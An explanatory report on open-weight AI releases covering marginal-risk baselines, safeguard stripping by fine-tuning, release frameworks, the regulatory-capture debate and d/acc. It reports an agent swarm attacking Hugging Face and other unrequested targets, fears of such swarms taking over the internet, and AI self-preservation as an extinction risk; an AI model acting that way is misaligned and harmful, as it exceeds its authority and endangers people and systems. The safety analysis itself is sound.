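### Which baseline the 2026 tests used

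In 2026 government institutes did much of the comparable work, usually by finding which closed model a new open one matched. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 and similar in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, though CAISI considered it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

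How much risk Kimi K3 added depends on the baseline. On a test of writing attacks for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it scored well below the leading American models, which averaged about 76%, but above GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A defender of the release could point out that K3 added no ability beyond what closed models already offered, while a critic could point out that it set a new record for models anyone can download.

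Models with matching scores can also pose different risks. K3 helped develop attacks without refusing, and GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models CAISI compared it with. When a closed model is dangerous enough for its developer to add special safeguards, an open model with the same ability adds risk because it gives attackers that ability without the safeguards. Price matters too, since the open models are much cheaper to run.

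### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of the lag depend on the subject and on who does the measuring:

| Measured by | Date of estimate | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and measures how long ago closed models reached the score that open models have now. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored about 152. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored about 153. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so a one-month difference in the lag is not very meaningful.

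Open models may also be further behind closed ones than public benchmarks suggest. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers can train on public questions or tune their models to do well on them.

It is not clear that the lag is shrinking in general. Epoch AI's average was about three months in October 2025 and slightly longer in May 2026. In cyber, though, the UK's AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months.

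A short lag between developers strengthens the case for any single release. If several developers are close behind the frontier, one that holds back its model may delay public access to a similar model by only a month or two, until a competitor publishes one. The marginal risk of releasing is then the extra misuse during that time. This assumes that the competitor will publish. If each developer releases its model because it expects the others to, their expectations can all be correct and their releases can still jointly cause the harm.

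The same short lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Defenders would have had until November before an open model caught up if the lag were seven months, but only until August if it were four. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning about this loss of time.

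### Permanent releases and a moving baseline

Marginal risk describes one release on one date, and most of the objections to it start from that.

A developer can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it, though it can still publish a harmless one that it withheld out of too much caution. The estimate of risk therefore has to stay accurate for as long as people keep copies, even as programmers write better software for running the model as an agent and find better ways to train it further. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools, and they acknowledge that more elaborate ones might have got better performance from gpt-oss.

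Tests are also better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger making this point to Canada's parliament in February 2026. That month Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out Opus 4.6 helping moderately well-funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could at least keep monitoring how people used the model and restrict it later.

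Small additions also accumulate. If ten releases each raise the risk by 2%, together they raise it by

1.02¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 22%

and 35 such releases would double it. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves: a series of releases could gradually bring open models to a "High" or even "critical" level without any one of them being a big step. They recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

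This is hard to notice because the baseline moves. All three rivals in the gpt-oss study were open-weight models, and gpt-oss then joined the baseline for whoever published next. The least careful developer therefore makes everyone else's releases look safer. Suppose a government forbade any release that added more than 3% to the risk. If each developer compared its model with the level of risk at the time of release, all ten releases in the example would pass. If they had to use the level before the first release, the second would fail, because the total increase would be 4%.

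Some critics would therefore set a fixed limit. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". On this view, the fact that something equally dangerous is already available does not justify an open release.

### What defenders of the standard can reply

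The best reply is that the baseline moves because the models already available change. By August 2025 anyone could download DeepSeek R1, and keeping gpt-oss private would not have changed that. OpenAI would have given up the benefits of the release and prevented very little harm. A developer deciding whether to release a model has good reason to ask what difference the release will make.

The 22% figure also assumes that every release adds risk. If ten developers publish models with much the same abilities, the first may add 2% and the rest almost nothing. The danger of an old model can also fade once attackers have better ones. Defenders adapt too, which is why Kapoor and colleagues include the ease of new defences in their method. But none of this guarantees that the total risk stays low. Open models have become much more capable since 2024, so later releases have not just duplicated earlier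 ones.

Defenders of openness can add that a fixed limit needs its own justification. If a search engine provides the same help as a model that exceeds the limit, keeping the model private protects nobody. The model may also be the wrong place to intervene. Bommasani and colleagues think some measures work better closer to the harm, as checks on DNA orders do.

These replies work better for a developer than for a government. OpenAI could not stop DeepSeek from publishing R1, but a government can influence many releases over several years, so it has more reason to care about the total risk. It could use marginal risk to judge whether a particular release matters, and a fixed reference point to notice when many minor releases have added up to a major change. That reference point would be hard to choose. Zhang notes that even comparisons of marginal risk need shared baselines, which are often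 hard to establish.

### Safeguards built for open weights

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards with enough effort, so researchers have looked for protection that doesn't depend on the model refusing requests.

The most developed method is filtering the training data, which means removing dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. In experiments by Kyle O'Brien and others, models trained on filtered data had much less knowledge of biological threats and withstood more than ten times as much harmful retraining as models whose safeguards were added later. Casper and colleagues note that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. It also removed many harmless documents. The models had about 7 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models.

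OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well in biology. This may be because half of a very large amount of biology data is still enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it covers a whole scientific field, and less well for niche topics or for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests.

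Filtering has two other limits. A model can still use information it never learned if a user supplies a document containing it or lets the model search the web, and OpenAI's biology version of gpt-oss had a browser. It is also unclear how well filtering could work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

Modular training might avoid some of the waste. The developer keeps dangerous material in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of weights. It can then publish the model without those weights and keep the full version for vetted users, such as laboratories working on vaccines. Tse and colleagues cite work from July 2026 in which Anthropic researchers used this method, but only at small scale. The developer would also have to decide before training which abilities to separate, and some may not separate cleanly from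 the rest.

Staged release changes when a model becomes available without changing the model itself. Z.ai tried it with GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because it was worried that the model's abilities could serve attackers as well as defenders. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered the model through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. It could have stopped at any stage before the last. The partners presumably also got a head start on fixing their own systems. But the published model could still write the Firefox attacks, so staging can give defenders more time without making the final release harmless.

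### The release procedure of November 2026

Z.ai contributed to the Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework, the most detailed release procedure for open models so far. Tse and colleagues intend it only for models near the frontier. They combine marginal risk with a worst-case test much like OpenAI's. They cover risks from misuse and accidents but not loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk.

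A developer following the procedure would begin before training, by deciding what data to leave out and estimating how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Before release it would do two kinds of analysis:

- Worst case. Evaluators with full access to the weights alter the model to find out the most that a well-funded attacker could get from it.
- Marginal risk. The developer compares the model with existing tools and closed models. A model that surpasses the closed frontier needs the most intensive testing, including an outside audit. One well below the frontier needs only simplified tests.

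It would repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, the methods, the tools the model can use, or the form of release.

The developer then judges whether the risk is acceptable. Tse and colleagues want it to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what the model makes possible, and how well society could withstand the harm. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since its developer can't monitor or withdraw it. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

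| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have altered | Publishes the weights with documentation, and collects reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Releases in stages, admits only vetted users, or offers a hosted service while it considers publishing the weights |
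| Red | The model crosses a line for a particular danger, such as biological threats | Suspends the release and reassesses |

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the sites that host it, the businesses that use it and the people responsible for defence would have to limit the damage.

The procedure addresses several of the objections to marginal risk. Its red lines limit absolute risk, and Tse and colleagues tell developers to check periodically whether small increases have added up. But how much testing a model needs still depends on how far it is from the closed frontier, so the baseline still moves. As closed models improve, a model of fixed ability falls further behind and qualifies for lighter tests, even though it can help an attacker as much as before.

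The framework is also voluntary, although the law may require testing, and it leaves the final judgement largely to the company that wants to publish. That judgement would be hard even for a neutral party. Tse and colleagues accept that a model could be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a badly prepared one. Published weights are available in both at once, so a developer that took this seriously would have to set its limit by the least prepared country its model could reach.

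## The claim that risk rules protect large companies from competition

A developer that followed the release procedure of November 2026 would have to pay for worst-case tests and, near the frontier, for an outside audit. Google could afford that easily, but a start-up might not. Many people who signed counter-statements fear that risk-focused regulation would leave AI to a few large companies. Some are worried only about the cost, which would burden small companies even if all the rules' supporters meant well. Others accuse the large companies of wanting the rules because they burden smaller competitors. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

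In *AI Insight Forum*, Surman (2023) told the Senate that a restrictive licensing system would turn a few dominant companies into "gatekeepers", and that some of those lobbying for rules wanted to lock in their market position. But he also thought binding rules should apply to small companies and open-source developers.

### What a fixed cost does to a small developer

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for a yearly audit that costs $2 million. A company with revenue of $500 million would spend 0.4% of it on the audit. A company with revenue of $10 million would spend 20%, which is probably more than its whole profit, if it has one. A threshold changes the result, and it matters what the threshold measures:

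| Developer | Everyone pays | Only companies with revenue of $500 million or more pay | Only developers of frontier models pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million revenue, frontier model | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 million revenue, ordinary model | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| $10 million revenue, frontier model | 20% | 0 | 20% |

With a revenue threshold, a start-up that has built a frontier model pays nothing, but nobody has to test the model either. This is a problem for open-weight models, because a company that gives its weights away may earn very little from a model that could do a lot of damage. A capability threshold closes this gap, but the start-up would again have to spend 20% of its revenue on the audit. That figure exaggerates the hardship, though. Nobody trains a frontier model on revenue of $10 million, so the start-up must have raised money from investors. If it spent $500 million on training,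 the audit would add 0.4% to that cost.

Legislators can also set two revenue thresholds. The LessWrong post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes a draft federal bill that does this for developers who use enough computing power. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue would have to publish a transparency report with each release and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Those with at least $500 million would also need a published safety framework and an audit twice a year. Hardly any company currently falls between the two thresholds, so the lower one makes little difference for now.

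Some evidence from privacy law suggests that rules without such exemptions favour large firms. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites when the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention. So the fear is reasonable, though the study doesn't show how large or lasting the effect of an AI law would be.

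Amodei wants mandatory tests, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he draws on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy to warn that requirements of little value can end up taking 95% of the compliance work. A company can change its policy when this happens, but changing a law is much harder.

Waiting for approval can cost more than the audit. A start-up that spends $1 million a month loses $3 million if it waits three months. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of his science and technology council, has made this objection repeatedly. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) quotes him warning of "long queues" at any new agency, which Sacks compares to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn accepts that large firms find compliance easier, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants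 despite food safety rules. The comparison is a bit too favorable to regulation, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

Sacks's best point is that large labs can absorb fixed costs because each sells a single family of models, whereas businesses are creating many small custom ones (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If a bank had 50 custom versions of a model and each needed a $2 million audit every year, the audits would cost the bank $100 million a year. A revenue threshold wouldn't exempt the bank, because it is a large company.

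A legislator could exempt changes that use little additional computing power. That would spare the bank, but it would also exempt someone who uses little computing power to strip the safeguards from a dangerous model. The exemption would probably have to depend on what the change does as well as how much computing power it uses, and someone would have to check whether each change qualifies.

### Baptists, bootleggers and airlines

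In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen takes his version of the capture argument from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists made the moral argument for Prohibition in the United States because they thought alcohol ruined lives. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition because they could sell alcohol illegally without competition from legal sellers.

In Andreessen's account, the Baptists of AI are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the largest American banks grew even larger. He also counts people who are paid to warn about AI as likely bootleggers, but the same standard might apply to investors whose companies would save money if there were no rules.

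The story is a good warning about who may end up writing a law, but it can't show whether the law is needed. Laws against drink-driving, for example, save lives even though taxi companies profit from them.

Aviation regulators have failed in opposite ways. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly between American cities, and it admitted no new major airline in forty years. Congress began to remove these controls in 1978, and new airlines quickly entered the market, although the safety rules stayed in place. Amodei wants AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces those safety rules. But that agency let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Capture can therefore make safety rules too weak as well as too strict.

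### Amodei's proposals of September and November 2026

Sacks first made his charge against Anthropic in October 2025. In *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Pietsch (2025) quotes him calling the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. The charge became more important in September 2026, when Amodei called for AI companies to slow down.

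Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for pacing frontier AI. The first is that AI had started to contribute so much to building the next generation of AI that progress might become too fast for anyone to control. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked Hugging Face's systems and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within a year. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

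His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Within hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had backed the general direction, as Berkowitz (2026) describes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

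On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their frontier models, including those they use only internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or even a training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks.
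4. A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop the next.
5. An agency would stop models that passed a certain level of ability without safeguards to match.

Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, thinks the second and fifth points together come close to requiring a licence to train. A licence requirement is much stricter than the disclosure laws Anthropic supported in 2025.

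Sacks called the November plan obvious regulatory capture. Some people who want more regulation have similar worries. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticises Trump for thinking that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. He also points out that when Anthropic asked everyone to slow down, it was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

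Amodei (2025) had already answered the general charge in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He noted that California's law applies only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption for smaller companies. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them use its models. In an August 2026 post that Kahn quotes, he said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

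The exemption is a good answer to the argument about cost. The point about customers is weaker because it covers only start-ups that build on Claude. Start-ups that train rival models or help businesses replace Claude with an open model are competitors.

### What would distinguish capture from sincere concern

A company that wants to use regulation against its competitors should prefer rules that cost them more than they cost the company itself. Amodei's five points count against the claim because they mostly burden frontier companies, including Anthropic, and the power to stop an internal training run could be very expensive for the leading company.

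The details could change that, however. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of a rival, and both have to wait three months before using each new model to build the next. Both slow down, but the rival stays about four months behind. A limit on models' abilities works differently, because the leader reaches it first and has to stop while others catch up. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers limits on ability to limits on computing power, partly because they reward companies for making their models safer. A company that mainly wanted to protect its lead would have more reason to prefer the waiting period alone.

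In September, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic has since brought in evaluators, pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. It has also adopted a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September.

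The companies therefore partly pass the test. But a company that believes in the danger could still refuse to slow down alone, because it might expect less careful rivals to overtake it. That is why it would want a law. So although voluntary sacrifices are good evidence of a company's sincerity, their absence is much weaker evidence of regulatory capture.

It also matters whether a company asks for protection in return for accepting rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law shouldn't protect AI companies from liability. An industry seeking regulatory capture would normally want a federal law that limits state rules and protects companies that comply from liability.

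Anthropic's lobbying has been less clear. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording imprecise and said it would rewrite it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company was willing to accept a compromise he considered inadequate. The next bill Anthropic supports will probably be better evidence of its intentions than another essay.

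Amodei was publishing research on AI risk in 2016, years before he had a company to protect, so he probably didn't invent the fear for commercial reasons. But he could sincerely believe in the danger and still be biased about how to address it. Agreements between leading companies to slow down need particular care, since competition law exists partly to stop firms from jointly restricting what they produce. Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants would need government support for legal reasons.

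### How open weights could increase competition

Many signatories see fewer restrictions on open models as the remedy for a concentrated market. Chilson (2025) told a House committee that the best way to expand competition in AI was to remove old regulatory barriers and resist adding new ones. Open weights could help competition in four ways.

A new company can enter the market without training a model from scratch. If it wants to sell a tool for reading insurance contracts, it can download a general model, fine-tune it on contracts, and pay only for the fine-tuning and for running the model.

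Open models can lower prices because many companies may host the same one. If one company charges far more than the computers cost to run, another can offer the same weights for less. Open models can also push down the prices of closed ones. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens (word fragments), compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI launched the cheaper o3-mini less than two weeks later and cut the price of o3 by 80% that June. Better hardware and software were also lowering costs, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to DeepSeek.

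Switching becomes easier because a customer can move the same model to another host or to its own machines. The customer would still have to test everything again if it changed models.

The customer also depends less on one supplier. When the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreign businesses that relied on them had no copy to fall back on. Kahn reports that the British government later began assessing how much economic damage the country would suffer if it lost access to such models. Open weights would prevent that failure, but they could create another if thousands of businesses relied on one popular open model that turned out to have a serious flaw.

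### How much people use open models, and what they save

Frank Nagle, who signed the economists' statement, has done some of the most relevant research. In a 2024 paper on ordinary open-source software, Manuel Hoffmann, Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used programs once would cost about $4 billion, and that the total would be $8.8 trillion if every company that uses them had to write its own version. The larger figure reflects how widely businesses share this code, but it isn't a realistic estimate of what they would lose without it, because most would buy a commercial program instead.

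Nagle and Daniel Yue studied AI models directly in a 2025 paper, "The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy". They combined prices and benchmark scores with records from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many models. Closed models cost roughly six times as much as open models on average, and open models achieved about 90% of their performance, but closed models still handled about 80% of the tokens. Because open models are cheap, they brought in only about 4% of the revenue.

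They then looked for cases where someone had used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on the benchmarks. Moving those users to the open model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimated possible savings of about $25 billion in 2025.

The $25 billion figure is probably too high. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can easily change models, and they account for only a small part of the market. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, so some customers who seemed irrational may have known about weaknesses that the public scores didn't show. Others may have been paying for reliability, security or legal guarantees. Nagle also advises the Linux Foundation, which signed the industry letter of July 2026, but the study's limits don't depend on who wrote it.

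Other estimates of use depend heavily on whom the researchers counted:

| Who measured | What they measured | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | Tokens on OpenRouter, mid-2025 | About 20% |
| OpenRouter and a16z | Tokens on OpenRouter, late 2025 | About a third |
| Menlo Ventures | Use by large American businesses, 2025 | 11%, down from 19% a year earlier |

The last two estimates come from investors with opposite interests. Andreessen's firm has a stake in companies that build open models, and Menlo Ventures is a major investor in Anthropic. Both estimates could still be right, because developers who pay by the token may have been moving towards open models while large businesses moved away from them. All three estimates predate Kimi K3 and the other strong open models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how widely open models are used today.

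Open models therefore probably save some users a lot of money and limit what closed developers can charge. There is less evidence that they have weakened the position of the leading companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by August 2026, although cheap open alternatives were available throughout.

### Who gains from free models

Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it can profit when the models are free, just as a printer company would sell more printers if ink were free. Economists call such products complements. Nvidia also benefits from having many customers instead of a few very large ones, especially as Google and Amazon design their own chips. As Parekh points out, a limit on computing power would hurt Nvidia directly, but limits on what the models can do might not.

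A cloud provider gains in much the same way, because most businesses that download a large model will rent computers to run it. Microsoft's interest is mixed, since it also owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. In the week of Amodei's second essay, four months after Microsoft led the industry letter, its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

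Andreessen's firm owns shares in many start-ups that would have to pay for closed models if there were no open ones. It has also invested in OpenAI and in Mistral, which publishes many of its models. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) criticises Sacks for steering policy while holding extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency. The project campaigns against corporate influence, but Sacks does have a conflict of interest if he profits from light regulation.

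Meta is the clearest example of a company whose practice followed its interests. When Mark Zuckerberg argued for open source in July 2024, he said that Meta, unlike closed developers, didn't depend on selling access to models. He also wanted to avoid relying on a competitor's system, as Meta relies on Apple's for its phone apps. Free models would weaken Meta's rivals without costing Meta much revenue.

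A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, citing safety. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first big model after Llama 4, without publishing the weights, though it hoped to open later versions. It still signed the industry letter that July. Meta's capital spending had risen from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, which gave it more reason to keep its models to itself. Safety may have been part of the reason for the change, but it is hard to separate from the financial motive.

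Closed laboratories have interests of their own. Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from models that customers can't download, and could presumably charge more if governments kept open competitors off the market. Amodei points out that the company gives up some revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, but the export controls he supports would also slow its Chinese rivals. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the possibility of hypocrisy on both sides, since Sacks and his colleagues came from the technology industry they were protecting, and Anthropic was raising billions to advance a technology it said it feared.

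Interests like these are a reason to check a company's evidence, but not to reject its conclusion. A company's argument is more informative when it goes against the company's own interest. Amodei's support for liability is an example, and if Nvidia supported limits on computing power, that would be another.

### What open weights leave concentrated

Some critics think the argument over open and closed models overlooks the power large companies have because they control much of what else developers need. In "Open (For Business)" (2023), a paper they later developed for *Nature*, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker examined these other needs: computing power, data, people to prepare the data, and software tools. The most widely used tools for building models, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from Meta and Google. When outsiders build on these tools, the two companies can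 easily use their improvements.

The three accept that openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but they deny that it will spread power by itself. They also warn that companies use the language of openness to avoid regulation. Surman raised a similar worry in 2023, when he told the Senate that some companies were using openness as "a facade".

Kimi K3 shows how much computing power still matters. Even if each of its weights takes up only half a byte, the model needs

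2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

of memory. That would fill eight of Nvidia's B200 chips almost completely before the model had answered anyone, and a server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A small business will probably rent one, quite possibly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which together have about 60% of the cloud market. Kahn reports that Amodei also thinks open models only partly solve the problem of concentrated power, because they take so much computing power to train and run.

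*Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) applies this criticism to both letters of July 2026, which Scott thinks complement each other. In his view, open weights would spread AI through the economy and public life, while the few companies at the frontier would become indispensable in deciding what counts as dangerous and how to control it. This would create two tiers, with those same companies at the top.

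This is a fair description of what could happen, but it underrates what customers gain. A business that can choose between ten hosts is in a stronger position than one that can buy only from Anthropic, even if all ten use Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot also came close to the frontier, though neither was among the companies that dominated it in 2023. Open weights seem to spread power over the use of models much more than power over training the next ones. Competition law or public computing facilities might do more to spread power over training.

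### Making open weights compulsory

Jake Gold, a software engineer who works on AI infrastructure, proposes using open weights to slow frontier AI development. In *An open letter to Dario*, published the same day as Amodei's September essay, Gold (2026) asked Amodei to support a law requiring open weights for any AI model a company offers to the public. Models that a company uses only internally would be exempt.

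Gold thinks that all the other rules Amodei has asked for would end in regulatory capture. He argues that only the leading laboratories understand the technology well enough to help write the rules, and that each incident would lead to another requirement that large companies could afford more easily than small ones. He also says that no rule gets removed, but the history of airline regulation contradicts this.

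He doesn't explain how his law would slow development, but presumably it would do so by reducing profits. If Anthropic had to publish a model on the day it went on sale, other companies could host it immediately and charge less, because they wouldn't have to recover the cost of training. Anthropic would then struggle to earn back what it had spent, and investors would have less reason to fund the next model.

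This might work to some extent, but the exemption for internal models is a serious weakness. A laboratory could keep its best model private and sell the software or drugs that the model helped it develop. It could also use the model to build the next one, the danger that worries Amodei most. Gold says his law leaves nothing "to game or dodge", but lawyers would soon argue about whether a model sold to a thousand selected businesses is available to the public.

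The law might also speed up the companies behind the leaders, since they could start from each new frontier model for free instead of training their own. Chinese developers have kept advancing while publishing their weights, so the loss of exclusive control doesn't always stop investment. And nobody could withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. Gold's proposal would suit someone who fears concentrated power far more than misuse, but it would make matters worse for someone with the opposite priorities.

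Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a milder form of compulsory openness. Large laboratories would have to publish small "analog" models, trained similarly to their largest closed models and distilled from them. Outsiders could use these to develop safety methods and study how the models work, without getting the most dangerous abilities. Lawmakers would have to specify how closely the small model must resemble the large one, since some behaviour may appear only in the large one. Customers would keep paying for the full-size model, so the rule would help researchers more than it would increase competition.

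## Defensive technology as an alternative to restriction

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, worries about both the misuse of AI and the concentration of power over it, and wants to reduce both dangers by building technology that protects people. If hospital computers were very hard to break into and a new vaccine could reach everyone within weeks, it would matter much less who could download a powerful model. The plan depends heavily on how fast such protection reaches the people who need it.

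### Where Buterin parts from Andreessen

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agrees with much of the manifesto Andreessen had published the month before. He thinks technology has done far more good than harm, citing mainly a century of rising life expectancy in which even the world wars appear only as dips. He also thinks a decade of delay would be extremely harmful and that American drug regulators are far too willing to hold up new treatments.

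Buterin disagrees with Andreessen, who trusts markets to steer technology. He says the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it, and that solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. He thinks that if everyone simply maximises profit, the world will get too much of some technologies and too little of others.

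He also treats AI as a special case. People feared the printing press and the aeroplane, and on balance the pessimists were wrong, but neither invention could think. Buterin considers AI a new kind of mind that may overtake ours, so he compares it with humans surpassing monkeys. He has three fears:

- Extinction. An AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and protect itself, and people could get in the way of both.
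- Irrelevance. Even if a superintelligent AI were friendly, people might end up as something like its pets.
- Permanent dictatorship. A handful of rulers could use AI to watch a whole country, and robot soldiers would not refuse orders.

He fears dictatorship, so he is suspicious of plans that put AI in a few trusted hands. He ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather give one group a ten-year lead in advanced AI or delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone. In all nine, most respondents chose the delay. The polls weren't representative, but they suggest why even some people who fear AI resist licensing.

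Buterin is not confident in the opposite plan either, in which many developers build rival AIs that keep each other in check. Ethereum's developers needed deliberate effort to cut the leading program's share of the network from over 70% to under 45%, so that no single program would run most of it. He fears that an AI able to improve itself would pull ahead too quickly for anyone to restore the balance.

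### Four kinds of defence

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for defence, but also for decentralisation, democracy and differential. He wants people to speed up four kinds of protection:

- Biological. This includes cleaner indoor air, ultraviolet lamps that kill germs, cheap tests and early warning of outbreaks. He hopes that people around the world could eventually get a vaccine within a month of a pandemic starting.
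- Physical. He cares less about missile defence than about infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, he says, so places that can manage without them would be safer.
- Cyber. Examples are hardened operating systems, security chips in phones, and cryptography that lets someone prove they are a citizen without revealing which one.
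- Informational. These tools are for disputes in which people don't agree on who the attacker is. His favourite is Community Notes on X, which adds a correction to a post when users with different politics find it helpful.

Most of these technologies protect people without anyone having to decide who is dangerous. An air filter works against natural and artificial viruses, and its owner can't use it to censor anybody. Buterin thinks greater safety lets societies be freer, and points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with a weak central government.

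The main difficulty is getting someone to pay for defensive technology. A restaurant that installs germ-killing lamps bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people its customers would have infected later. Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) notes that Buterin doesn't say how the market would have to change to favour defence. The LessWrong post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* adds that Buterin's plan relies on builders choosing to follow it and on other people admiring them for it, though incentives usually shape culture in the end.

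Private money has helped a little. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, promoted a programme for founders of defensive start-ups. The programme paid their living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000. This kind of funding suits products with paying customers, such as security software, but clean air in schools will probably need public money.

### Protective technology first

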